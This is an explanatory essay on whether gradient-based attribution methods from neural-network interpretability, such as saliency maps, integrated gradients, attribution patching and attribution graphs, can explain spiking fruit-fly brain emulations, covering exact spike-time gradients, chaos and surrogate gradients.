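# Interpreting spiking brain emulations without gradient-based attribution

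## Gradient-based attribution and spiking brain emulations

A brain emulation is a computer simulation meant to reproduce a particular brain's activity neuron by neuron, from the brain's measured wiring and the properties of its cells. The most complete ones in late 2026 copy the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, and their neurons signal in spikes, the brief all-or-none pulses that real neurons mostly use. Running such a simulation doesn't explain how it works. If someone stimulates a simulated fly's sugar-sensing neurons and the motor neurons of its mouthparts fire, they still have to work out which of the well over a hundred thousand other neurons mattered.

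People who study artificial neural networks have the same problem and have built tools that score how much each input, neuron or connection contributed to a chosen output. These scores are called attributions. Most of the tools that need little compute use calculus, which requires the system's output to change smoothly as its inputs change. A neuron that either fires or doesn't seems not to meet this requirement, so it is unclear how many of these tools can help with a spiking emulation.

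### Gradients and the backward sweep

For a network with many inputs and a single output number, F, the derivative of F with respect to one input is the rate at which F changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If raising the input by 0.001 raises F by 0.003, the derivative is about 3. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each input.

The slow way to get a gradient is to nudge each input in turn and run the network again. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels that means 10,000 extra runs. Backpropagation gets the whole list from one run forwards and one sweep backwards. The forward run records the value of every internal unit. The sweep then starts at the output and moves back layer by layer. At each unit it takes the rates already worked out for the units just downstream, multiplies each by the local rate at which the present unit moves that downstream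 unit, and adds up the products. This is the chain rule, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, identify as the way backpropagation works. For an input x that reaches the output F through hidden units h₁, h₂ and so on, it reads

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x} = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x}$$

with one product for each hidden unit on the way.

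A toy example shows why the number of inputs hardly matters. Suppose an input x feeds two hidden units, h₁ = 2x and h₂ = −x, and the output is F = 4h₁ + 5h₂. The derivative of F with respect to x is 4·2 + 5·(−1) = 3. If a thousand more inputs feed the same two hidden units, each needs its own local rates, but they all reuse the 4 and the 5, which the sweep computes only once. The sweep passes over each connection once, as the forward run did, so it takes a small multiple of the forward run's compute however many inputs the network has.

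If the local rate of change at any unit on a path is zero, the product of the rates along that path is also zero, and the units before it get no credit through that path.

### What the tools compute

The simplest tool is the saliency map, which displays the gradient as a picture. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the linear case. If a network's score for the class "dog" were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. Real networks are not linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates them, and the weights of that function are the gradient. So they scored each pixel by the absolute value of its derivative (the largest across the three colour channels, for a colour image), which takes a single backward pass. The maps located objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest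 with 46.4% error, against 29.9% for the winner, although the network's training included no object locations.

The method is already available in fly neuroscience, but for a smooth model without spikes. Connectome Interpreter's *Saliency*, a documentation page for software that analyses the fly's connectome (its wiring diagram), defines the same score "for a differentiable model" and extends it from inputs to any neuron.

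The gradient at a single point can be a misleading measure of how much an input contributed to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-input example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from x = 1 onwards. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so a saliency map gives the only input no credit.

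Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slope along the whole way instead of reading it at the end. The user picks a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image, and the score of input i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As α runs from 0 to 1, the input slides in a straight line from the baseline to the real one. In the example the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, exactly the change in output. That is no accident. Integrated gradients have a property called completeness:

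$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

The input scores sum to the difference between the output on the real input and the output on the baseline. In practice, an average over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral, and each point requires its own gradient computation.

Completeness requires F to be continuous everywhere, a condition that Sundararajan and colleagues state in a footnote. F can have kinks but not jumps. If we replace the ramp in the example with a step from 0 to 1 at x = 1, the slope is zero on both sides of the step, so the integral is zero even though the output changes by 1. Ordinary image and language networks meet the condition, so it is a technicality for their users.

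Both tools began as ways of scoring inputs, but much of the recent work on language models scores internal components instead. This work starts from an experiment called activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, one that produces the behaviour being studied and one that doesn't, then reruns the first while replacing a single component's activation with its value from the second. The resulting change in output is that component's effect. Activation patching is a real intervention, but every component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in one 70-billion-parameter model reading a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

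Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. For a component n, with L the output measure,

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n_{\text{second}} - n_{\text{first}}\big)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

The activation difference measures how far the patch would move the component, and the gradient, taken on the first prompt, measures how fast the output would change if its response were linear. Kramár and colleagues point out that two forward runs and one backward sweep cover every component. But the response usually isn't linear, so the estimates "can be far off" (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*). For one robot-control model, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the estimates and the experimental results.

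One can also replace the gradient at a single point with an average along a path. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this for language models by multiplying the activation difference by the gradient averaged over several points between the two inputs. This method applies integrated gradients inside the network, and it also scores all components together.

### Attribution graphs

A score for each component doesn't show how the components work together. Attribution graphs are meant to show this, but they take more work to set up. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word's position to another, and blocks of ordinary neurons called multilayer perceptrons, which transform it. Single neurons in those blocks tend to respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute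 for the blocks whose units, called features, are far more numerous, mostly inactive at any moment, and easier to label. The original model with this substitute in place of the blocks is called the replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.

Half is not good enough to explain a particular output, so for each prompt they made two further adjustments. They added error terms that make up whatever the substitute got wrong on that prompt, and they froze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they took there. After that, features act on one another linearly. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

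$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where a_s is how active the source is, and w is the derivative of the target's input with respect to the source's activity, with the frozen parts treated as constants. The edges coming into a feature sum to its total input. In one case the prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group, through features that promote that word's first letter, to the output.

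The freezing simplifies the arithmetic, but it means the graph can't explain why attention went where it did. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the adjusted model behaves identically to the original only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input. Matching outputs also don't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis, which they test by perturbing features in the original model and seeing whether the predicted effects follow. The results mostly matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

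The method spread quickly. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released it for open-weight models, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied it to a model that processes images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applied it to image generators. *DifFRACT* also tested its graphs by removing their nodes one at a time in the original generators and comparing the effects with the graphs' predictions. The median rank correlations for three generators were 0.57, 0.64 and 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the ordering. Computing a graph for one of these generators took 46 minutes on average on a high-end graphics processor. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four designs for the substitute units by measuring how much of the computation runs through features rather than error terms. The best design scored 0.617 out of 1 on the stricter of two measures.

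Practitioners' opinions are correspondingly mixed. Researchers from five organisations, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, report in a joint review on the website Neuronpedia that independent groups reproduced many of the original findings. They also complain that a graph covers only one prompt (how the model adds 57 and 39, for example, but not how it adds in general), that the features can break up geometric structure in the original model, and that error terms are often so common that they prevent tracing altogether. Anthropic says it experimented with attribution graphs in the alignment assessment of its model Claude Opus 4.6.

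The ambition behind the graphs has since shrunk. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was turning from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more pragmatic work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar move at Anthropic, away from complete decomposition and towards research useful to safety within 6 to 18 months. Neither team gave up on gradients. One of Anthropic's newer tools, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It averages Jacobians, which are tables of derivatives with one gradient for each output, over many positions in text (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

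Gradient methods remain in daily use on systems that suit them, although even there their explanations are partial and sometimes wrong. Any method proposed for spiking emulations should have to work as well as gradient methods do on those systems, but it should not have to provide a complete explanation.

### How a spiking emulation runs

The standard unit of a spiking emulation is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, or LIF neuron. It has a voltage that sums its inputs and leaks away between them. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used 127,400 of these units to model the fly's whole central brain. For each neuron the model tracks a voltage v and an input g:

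$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - (v - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{\tau}$$

With no input, v returns to its resting value of −52 millivolts (mV) with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. Input moves v away from rest and decays with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds.

Everything so far is smooth, but the threshold at −45 mV introduces a discontinuity. When v reaches it, the neuron emits a spike, and v drops back to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds regardless of input. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike adds a fixed amount w to the input g of each downstream neuron. A neuron's spike train is the list of times at which it spiked, and other neurons receive nothing else from it. A computer simulates this in small time steps. Brian2, the simulator that Shiu and colleagues used, has a default step of 0.1 milliseconds. At that step size, one simulated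 second takes 10,000 updates of every neuron, and a spike train becomes a row of 10,000 entries, nearly all zeros with a few ones.

The weights w come from the wiring diagram. Electron microscopy supplies the number of synapses from one neuron to another, and a machine-learning prediction of the sender's chemical transmitter supplies the sign. Neurons predicted to release mainly GABA or glutamate count as inhibitory, so their spikes lower the receiver's voltage, and all others count as excitatory. Each synapse then contributes 0.275 mV. That number is the model's one free parameter, and Shiu and colleagues set it so that firing the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second drives a particular mouthpart motor neuron to about 80% of its maximum. Nothing else in the model is fitted or trained. The stimulated neurons receive random input spikes, and each experiment averages over 30 runs. (The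 number that fixes such random events is called the seed, and two runs with the same seed share the same noise.)

The equations can be solved by hand for a neuron at rest that receives a single spike from one upstream neuron. The voltage rises, peaks about 9 milliseconds after the input arrives, and falls again. The height of the peak is proportional to the number of synapses in the connection. With 161 excitatory synapses, the peak is 6.97 mV above rest. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so the neuron does not spike and the input has no effect downstream. With 162 synapses, the peak would be 7.02 mV, so the neuron spikes.

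### What exists in late 2026

Nobody has emulated a human brain, and no synapse-by-synapse wiring diagram of one exists. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, list complete diagrams for the nematode worm and the fly larva, along with reconstructions that now cover the adult fly's brain and nerve cord. Whole-brain spiking models have got furthest in the adult fly. The model by Shiu and colleagues agreed with 91% of the 164 experimental results they could check it against, mostly on feeding. A newsletter reposted by Human Progress describes a demonstration in which the company Eon connected an emulation based on that model to a physically simulated fly body.

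Minnick and colleagues modelled the nerve cord as well as the brain. Their network has 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses, and it uses the published parameters of the earlier model without tuning. They put it in a simulated body in which odours and approaching objects set the firing of sensory neurons, and the firing of leg motor neurons moves the legs. The simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources placed behind obstacles. A control network, in which every neuron kept its number of connections and their signs but got different partners, reached 18%, so much of the fly's success evidently depends on the measured wiring.

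These models are emulations only in a limited sense, however. Their wiring is measured, but their cell properties come from earlier studies and are identical for every neuron. The model by Shiu and colleagues leaves out the shapes of neurons, gap junctions (direct electrical connections), neurons that don't spike, neuropeptides (slow chemical signals), and internal states. Its neurons are also silent until something drives them, although many real neurons fire all the time.

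Minnick and colleagues ran into several of these gaps. The giant fiber, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump, failed to drive its motor neuron until they added a stand-in for the missing electrical connection by hand. A large neuron that normally damps activity in the fly's olfactory memory centre excited it instead, because the transmitter prediction gave it the wrong sign. With the synapses as read from the diagram, an odour activated 68% of the cells in that centre, compared with 5 to 10% in real flies. The team had to weaken one class of synapse to get near the real figure.

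An attribution for an emulation describes the simulation, so it is only as good a guide to the animal as the simulation is. For instance, in a model that starts out silent, an inhibitory neuron has no effect on targets that are already inactive. A perfectly accurate method will then give that neuron a score of zero, however much it matters in the fly.

### The argument against gradient methods

The case against using these tools on a spiking emulation is short enough to set out in full.

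Premise 1: Saliency maps, integrated gradients, attribution patching and attribution graphs all need gradients.

Premise 2: A spiking emulation has no useful gradients.

Conclusion: None of these tools will work on a spiking emulation.

Premise 1 looks safe, since the formula for each of these methods contains a derivative, but it is narrower than it seems. Attribution patching only estimates the result of changing one neuron and rerunning the simulation, and anyone who can run that experiment directly needs no derivative.

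Premise 2 depends on the spiking threshold. If the connection of 161 synapses discussed earlier is instead given a strength of 100, 150 or 170 synapses, a small change in that strength has no effect downstream, so the derivative of the spike count is zero at each of these settings. By the chain rule, everything further back then gets zero credit. Integrated gradients also fail, because the gradients from 150 to 170 sum to zero, while the neuron goes from no spikes to one and completeness requires a total of one.

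The word "useful" matters because a spiking simulation does have derivatives. The spike count's derivative is zero wherever it is defined, but the voltage below threshold varies smoothly, and so does the timing of a spike as long as the spike still occurs.

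## Whether a spiking simulation has a gradient

Papers on spiking networks often start from something like Premise 2. Braun and Vogels (2021), in *Online Learning Of Neural Computations From Sparse Temporal Feedback*, write that the gradient of a spike train is "zero everywhere except at spike times, where it is infinite". This is correct for the spike train but not for everything one might want to explain about a spiking simulation, as even a single neuron shows.

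### One neuron under constant drive

Take an LIF neuron with a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a threshold 20 mV above rest. It receives a constant drive D, expressed as the number of millivolts above rest at which the voltage would settle if there were no threshold. Starting from rest, the voltage after t milliseconds is D(1 − e^(−t/20)). Setting this equal to 20 gives the time of the first spike in milliseconds:

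$$t_1 = 20\,\ln\frac{D}{D-20}$$

After each spike, the voltage drops back to rest and climbs again, so the neuron spikes at t₁, 2t₁, 3t₁ and so on. If D is 20 mV or less, the neuron never spikes.

| Drive D (mV) | First spike (ms) | Slope of first spike time (ms per mV) | Spikes in 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.1 | 106.1 | −199 | 0 |
| 21 | 60.9 | −19 | 1 |
| 25 | 32.2 | −3.2 | 3 |
| 28 | 25.1 | −1.8 | 3 |
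| 29 | 23.4 | −1.5 | 4 |

Suppose an experimenter runs this neuron for 100 milliseconds and takes the number of spikes as the output to explain. The count is three at both D = 25 and D = 28, then jumps to four at about 28.03 mV. Its derivative is zero between jumps and undefined at them. A saliency map of this output would give the drive a score of zero, although the drive is the only thing making the neuron fire.

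The time of the first spike, t₁, has a useful derivative, unlike the spike count. At D = 25 its slope is −3.2 milliseconds per millivolt, so an extra 0.1 mV should bring the spike forward by 0.32 milliseconds, and the true figure is 0.316. The slope also predicts changes in the firing rate, because the neuron fires once every t₁ milliseconds. The rate is 31.1 spikes a second at D = 25, and the slope implies that it rises by about 3.1 for each extra millivolt. Extrapolating to D = 28 gives 40.3 spikes a second, against a true value of 39.9.

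The derivative of spike time with respect to the drive D grows in magnitude without limit as D approaches 20. The voltage is then almost flat when it reaches the threshold, so a tiny change in drive greatly changes when it crosses.

### Exact gradients from spike times

We can also get the slope of −3.2 without a formula for the spike time, which is fortunate, because a large network doesn't usually offer one. At the moment of a spike the voltage equals the threshold. If we raise some parameter p slightly, the voltage at that moment would be a little higher, so it must have crossed the threshold a little earlier. The shift is the extra voltage divided by the speed at which the voltage was climbing:

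$$\frac{dt}{dp} = -\,\frac{\partial v/\partial p}{dv/dt}$$

In the example with D = 25, an extra millivolt of drive adds 0.8 mV to the voltage by the time of the spike, when the voltage is rising at 0.25 mV per millisecond. Dividing 0.8 by 0.25 gives 3.2 ms per millivolt of drive.

In a network, shifting one spike shifts the input to every neuron that receives it, which shifts their spikes, and so on. The chain rule applies to these shifts as it does to ordinary activations. In *Event-Based Backpropagation can compute Exact Gradients for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wunderlich and Pehle (2020) used this to derive EventProp, a backward sweep for networks of LIF neurons.

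1. Run the network forwards as usual. For every spike, save its time and the synaptic current into the neuron that fired, because the current determines how fast its voltage was climbing.
2. Choose an output L that depends smoothly on spike times or voltages, such as the time of a motor neuron's first spike.
3. Go back through the run from the end to the start. Each neuron now carries two error values, λ_V and λ_I. Up to a constant factor, they are the rates at which L would change if something nudged the neuron's voltage or its input current at that moment. Both start at zero and vary smoothly between spikes.
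4. At each saved spike, collect the errors of the neurons that received it, multiply each by the strength of the connection, and add any direct effect of the spike's time on L. Divide by the climbing speed and pass the result to the neuron that fired.
5. For each connection, add up the receiver's λ_I at the times when the sender's spikes arrived.

The gradient for the connection from neuron i to neuron j is then

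$$\frac{dL}{dw_{ji}} = -\,\tau_{\text{syn}} \sum_{\text{spikes of } i} \lambda_{I,j}$$

where τ_syn is the time constant with which synaptic current decays. The backward sweep takes roughly as much computation as the forward run, and it needs no smoothing or approximation. Wunderlich and Pehle checked it on a neuron that received 100 random spike trains and drove a second neuron through a single connection. The output was the sum of the second neuron's spike times. EventProp's gradients agreed with those from nudging the weights and rerunning the simulation to within one part in ten million.

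EventProp is a training method, but it also produces something very close to an attribution. *Efficient Event-based Delay Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes the error values at a spike as that spike's "blame" for the network's loss (a measure of how badly it did the task). If we replace the loss with the firing of a motor neuron, every spike in the run gets a blame score for that firing.

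The same paper extends the method to connections with delays, and every connection in the fly model of Shiu and colleagues has a delay. That model also has a fixed pause after each spike, and Wunderlich and Pehle expect that the method can be extended to such pauses too. So nothing in the fly model's equations seems to rule out exact gradients of its spike times.

### Spikes that appear or vanish

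A spike time has a derivative only if the spike occurs. In the fly model, a single input spike makes a resting neuron fire if the connection has at least 162 excitatory synapses. Solving the model's equations shows that the neuron fires 8.6 milliseconds after the input arrives with 162 synapses, 8.0 with 163 and 6.5 with 170. With 161, it doesn't fire. The 162nd synapse therefore adds a full-strength spike in the middle of the run, and every downstream neuron receives it.

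An exact gradient does not show that removing synapses can eliminate the spike. At 170 synapses, the event-based derivative is about −0.14 milliseconds per synapse. Attribution patching would use this derivative to estimate that removing the whole connection delays the spike by about 24 milliseconds. In fact, the spike disappears once nine synapses are gone. A connection that starts with 161 synapses produces no output spike to differentiate, so it gets a score of zero, the same as a connection with one synapse.

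Wunderlich and Pehle acknowledge that the gradient exists for all connection strengths except those at which a spike is just appearing or vanishing. A random choice of strengths would almost never hit one of these exceptions. Near them, though, the voltage barely crosses the threshold, so the rate at which it rises approaches zero. Because the gradient has this rate in its denominator, it grows without bound. Training with the exact gradient therefore can't deliberately add or remove spikes.

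In my view this hurts attribution more than it hurts training.

Training takes small steps and can still work if it misses an occasional spike. Attribution usually compares a neuron's activity with no activity, and a change that large will often create or remove many spikes along the way.

### A neuron model whose spikes come and go at the end

In the constant-drive example, new spikes enter in a harmless way. As D rises from 20 mV, the first spike arrives from the infinitely distant future and enters a 100-millisecond run at its very end, when nothing remains for it to disturb. Klos and Memmesheimer (2023), in *Smooth Exact Gradient Descent Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, proved that another standard neuron model behaves like this for any pattern of input. In the quadratic integrate-and-fire neuron, the voltage V obeys

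$$\frac{dV}{dt} = V(V-1) + I$$

where I is the input current, and time is in units of the membrane time constant. Without input, a voltage below 1 falls back to 0, but a voltage above 1 feeds its own growth and reaches infinity in a finite time. That moment counts as the spike.

An LIF neuron's voltage can reach threshold at almost zero speed, in which case slightly weakening the input cancels the spike. In a quadratic neuron, slightly weakening the input can only delay the spike, because the voltage reaches infinity at infinite speed. As the input weakens further, the voltage stays near 1 for longer, until the spike would occur after the end of the run.

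Neurons that don't spike during the run still have no spike times to differentiate. Klos and Memmesheimer therefore continue the simulation past its end with an added drive until these neurons fire. The resulting "pseudospikes" don't affect the real run, but their times have gradients and show how close a silent neuron is to firing. With pseudospikes, a three-layer network that began almost completely silent learned to recognise handwritten digits with 97.3% accuracy.

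A fly emulation could use such neurons, but it would then be a different simulation, and someone would have to recalibrate it and check it against the fly experiments again. The change may not lose much accuracy, because the LIF neuron is already a crude copy of a fly neuron, and the quadratic one at least includes the self-amplification that produces real spikes. The number of spikes in a fixed run would still jump whenever a spike moved across the end of the run, but an output that gives spikes less and less weight towards the end would avoid this. The largest obstacle is probably scale, since the recurrent network in the paper (one whose connections form loops, as a brain's do) had ten neurons.

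### Averaging over noise

Another way to remove the jump is to make firing random. With escape noise, a neuron's chance of firing rises smoothly with its voltage. Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the Theoretical Underpinnings of Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, use an S-shaped curve,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (u - \theta)}}$$

where u is the voltage, θ the threshold and β the steepness. If β is 1 per millivolt, a neuron 1 mV below threshold fires with a probability of 27%, and one at threshold with a probability of 50%. Each run still gives a spike or no spike, but the average over many runs is p, which has a derivative everywhere. At 1 mV below threshold, it is about 0.2 per millivolt.

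The fly model probably has some of this smoothing already, because its stimulated neurons receive input spikes at random times. Two input spikes that are each too weak to fire a neuron can fire it together if they arrive close enough in time. As the connection gets stronger, the spikes can arrive further apart and still fire the neuron, so the probability of firing rises gradually. Shiu and colleagues report averages over 30 runs, which are therefore likely to respond more smoothly to changes than any single run.

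This average is arguably what most people want to explain. Unfortunately, backpropagation doesn't deliver its derivative. It works on one run at a time, and within a run each spike is still all or nothing, with a derivative of zero. Averaging those zeros gives zero. In Gygax and Zenke's terms, the derivative of the expected output is not the expected value of the derivative:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\mathbb{E}[y] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial y}{\partial w}\right]$$

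For a single neuron, one can write down its average output and differentiate that. For a network with several layers, the exact calculation takes too much computation, and nudging each weight in turn doesn't scale to large networks. Surrogate gradients can be seen as an approximation to the gradient of the average output that takes less computation.

### Models that are smooth throughout

The threshold and reset of an LIF neuron simplify how a real neuron spikes. In a real neuron, a rising voltage opens channels that let sodium in, which raises the voltage further, until other channels let potassium out and bring the voltage back down. Hodgkin–Huxley models describe these channels with differential equations, so the spike is a steep but continuous change in voltage and no reset is needed.

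*Jaxley* (Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues, 2025) is a simulator that backpropagates through models of this kind. One demonstration used a network of 2,000 realistically branched neurons and a million synapses. Simulating 200 milliseconds took 21 seconds on one graphics processor, and computing the gradient for all 3.2 million parameters took 144 seconds. Estimating the gradient by nudging each parameter separately would have taken more than two years.

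Most of the paper by Deistler and colleagues is about fitting models to data, but one experiment is close to attribution because it uses the same derivatives as a saliency map. They trained a biophysical network to recognise handwritten digits, then used the gradient to find a minimal change to an image of a 6 that made the network classify it as a 4.

Smooth voltages don't make every output smooth. Deistler and colleagues couldn't use the spike count as a fitting target, so they used measures such as the mean and standard deviation of the voltage. Communication between neurons can also reintroduce a threshold. Landsmeer, Movahedin and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADSEQ* that simulators normally detect a spike by checking whether the voltage has crossed a set level, even when the voltage itself follows Hodgkin–Huxley equations. That check needs the same special handling as an LIF spike.

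Missing data is a bigger obstacle to using such models than computing time. In *BrainFuse*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) derived exact gradients for Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and reduced training time to about 1.6 times that of LIF neurons, partly by using a less precise method of solving the equations. But a wiring diagram doesn't show how many channels of each type a neuron has, and as Deistler and colleagues note, experimenters can hardly ever measure all the relevant properties directly. A whole-brain model of this kind would have many more unknowns than the fly model, which has one free parameter.

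### What the simulators support

Some of the obstacles are only a matter of software. Shiu and colleagues ran the fly model in Brian2, which can't compute gradients, even for quantities that have well-defined ones. Neither can NEURON or NEST, two other widely used brain simulators. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) write in *A Differentiable Approach to Multi-scale Brain Modeling* that this forces researchers to use slower fitting methods and sometimes to search for parameters by hand.

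Developers can add gradients to a simulator that lacks them. Landsmeer and colleagues list GeNN, a simulator from 2016, as having no gradients, and a 2025 version of it as having exact ones through EventProp. Their own software adds a rule for differentiating spike times to JAX, a general-purpose library that backpropagates automatically, and it handles connections with different delays. Wang and colleagues use BrainPy, a brain simulator that is also built on JAX and relies on surrogate gradients. They demonstrated their training method on a network of only hundreds of neurons, but they argue that it scales to much larger networks.

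Moving the fly model to one of these systems would take some work but no new mathematics. It would not change which quantities have derivatives. Any software that differentiates a spike count correctly gives a derivative of zero.

### Gradients that exist but are useless

Even a smooth simulation with full software support can have unhelpful gradients, because small changes may grow until they dominate its behavior. *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) gives evidence of such growth in real brains. The researchers recorded from neurons in the part of a rat's cortex that processes input from its whiskers, and found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. By their analysis, this amplification makes voltages fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 mV in a way that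 carries no information.

Simulations can follow the growth further. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) used a detailed model of 31,346 rat cortical neurons. They fixed all its random events so that two runs from the same starting point would be identical, then added a single spike to one. The runs diverged rapidly and ended up on completely different courses. Even a tiny pulse of current that moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually had a similar result. When they replayed recorded input to each neuron, so that changes could no longer spread through the network, the same disturbances stayed small and died away.

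A system that amplifies tiny differences like this is chaotic, and Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, explain what chaos does to backpropagation. A simulation computes its state at each step, s_t, from the state before it. The effect of an early state on a late one is therefore a product with one factor for each step:

$$\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial s_0} = \frac{\partial s_t}{\partial s_{t-1}}\;\frac{\partial s_{t-1}}{\partial s_{t-2}}\cdots\frac{\partial s_1}{\partial s_0}$$

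Each factor is the Jacobian of a single step. The product grows exponentially if these factors typically stretch differences and vanishes if they typically shrink them. One simulated second of the fly model takes 10,000 steps, so a difference that grew by 0.1% at each step would grow about 22,000-fold in that second.

Metz and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simulated walking robot. With the randomness fixed, its performance varied smoothly with the controller's parameters over a few steps, but became extremely jagged over longer runs. Averaging over many seeds smoothed the curve, so the average had a reasonable slope. But the variance of the gradients that backpropagation computed for individual seeds grew exponentially with the length of the run, so averaging them would give the right slope only after an impractical number of runs. *PIPPS* (2019) calls this "the curse of chaos"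 and warns that training with such gradients could degenerate into a random walk.

One remedy is to cut the backward sweep into short pieces, which limits the growth but leaves out all the slower effects. When Metz and colleagues trained the robot through all 400 steps of a run, it never learned to walk. It learned with shorter pieces, but only within a narrow range of lengths. The alternative is to ignore the derivatives, change the parameters at random, rerun the simulation, and estimate the slope from the outputs. This can give a less noisy estimate of the same gradient, but becomes less efficient as the number of parameters rises.

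Some spiking networks are not chaotic. Deistler and colleagues built recurrent networks that went from stable to chaotic as the connections were strengthened, and they still trained one by gradient descent on a task lasting 500 milliseconds, or 20,000 steps. Klos and Memmesheimer kept their runs to ten membrane time constants, about 100 milliseconds, to avoid the problem.

The choice of output also matters. London and colleagues conclude that cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates, since precise spike times would be too unreliable. If so, it makes little sense to explain the exact time of a cortical spike, and an average rate is a better target. But Nolte and colleagues found that input from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, could briefly overcome the chaos in their model and produce spike times reliable to the millisecond. Gradients of spike times may be usable during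 these periods, even in an otherwise chaotic network.

Rat cortex may be a poor guide to the fly emulations, whose neurons are mostly silent until something drives them. The direct test is to run an emulation twice with the same seed, add one spike to the second run, and measure how far apart the runs drift. The extra spike can also change which random numbers later events receive. Nolte and colleagues ran into this problem and repeated their test with synapses that used no random numbers. If a fly emulation's runs drift apart as theirs did, even exact gradients will be of little use beyond short stretches of time.

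## Surrogate gradients and what they estimate

Most people who train spiking networks don't use exact gradients of spike times. They run the network with its hard threshold, then replace the threshold's missing derivative with a made-up slope in the backward pass. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, call the result a surrogate gradient. Unlike exact gradients, it works for spike counts and for neurons that stay silent, so it is an obvious candidate for attribution in a spiking emulation. Researchers have already used it to produce saliency maps for small spiking classifiers and to fit a model of mouse cortex, and the software package BrainTrace is designed to make it practical for large networks. It is less clear what the resulting numbers measure.

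### A hard threshold forwards, a smooth slope backwards

Let u be a neuron's voltage, θ its threshold, and S its output in one time step. In the forward run, S is 1 if u reaches θ and 0 otherwise. By the chain rule, the effect of a connection strength w on S is ∂S/∂u times ∂u/∂w. Only the first factor is a problem, and the backward sweep replaces it with the slope of some smooth function σ:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial w} \;\leftarrow\; \sigma'_{\beta}(u-\theta)\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial w}$$

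The arrow means replacement, not equality. The forward run is unchanged, so the simulation produces exactly the same spikes.

Increasing the steepness, β, confines the slope to voltages closer to the threshold. The table gives four common shapes, where x is u − θ in millivolts and β is 1 per millivolt.

| Shape | Formula for the slope | At threshold | 1 mV below | 3 mV below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
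| Sigmoid | β·σ(βx)·(1 − σ(βx)) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.045 |
| Fast sigmoid | 1/(1 + β\|x\|)² | 1 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Exponential | e^(−β\|x\|) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.050 |
| Triangle | 1 − β\|x\|, or 0 if negative | 1 | 0 | 0 |

People choose among these largely by trial and error. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Classification From Event-Based Vision Using Convolutional Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses a fifth shape, based on the arctangent, with a peak of 0.3 and a width tuned to its own network.

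The surrogate fixes one failure of exact gradients. In the fly model, a connection of 161 synapses is one synapse short of making a resting neuron fire, yet exact gradients give it no more credit than a single synapse. With the fast sigmoid at β = 1, the surrogate's slope at the peak voltage is 0.94 for the 161-synapse connection and 0.016 for the single synapse, so the larger connection gets far more credit.

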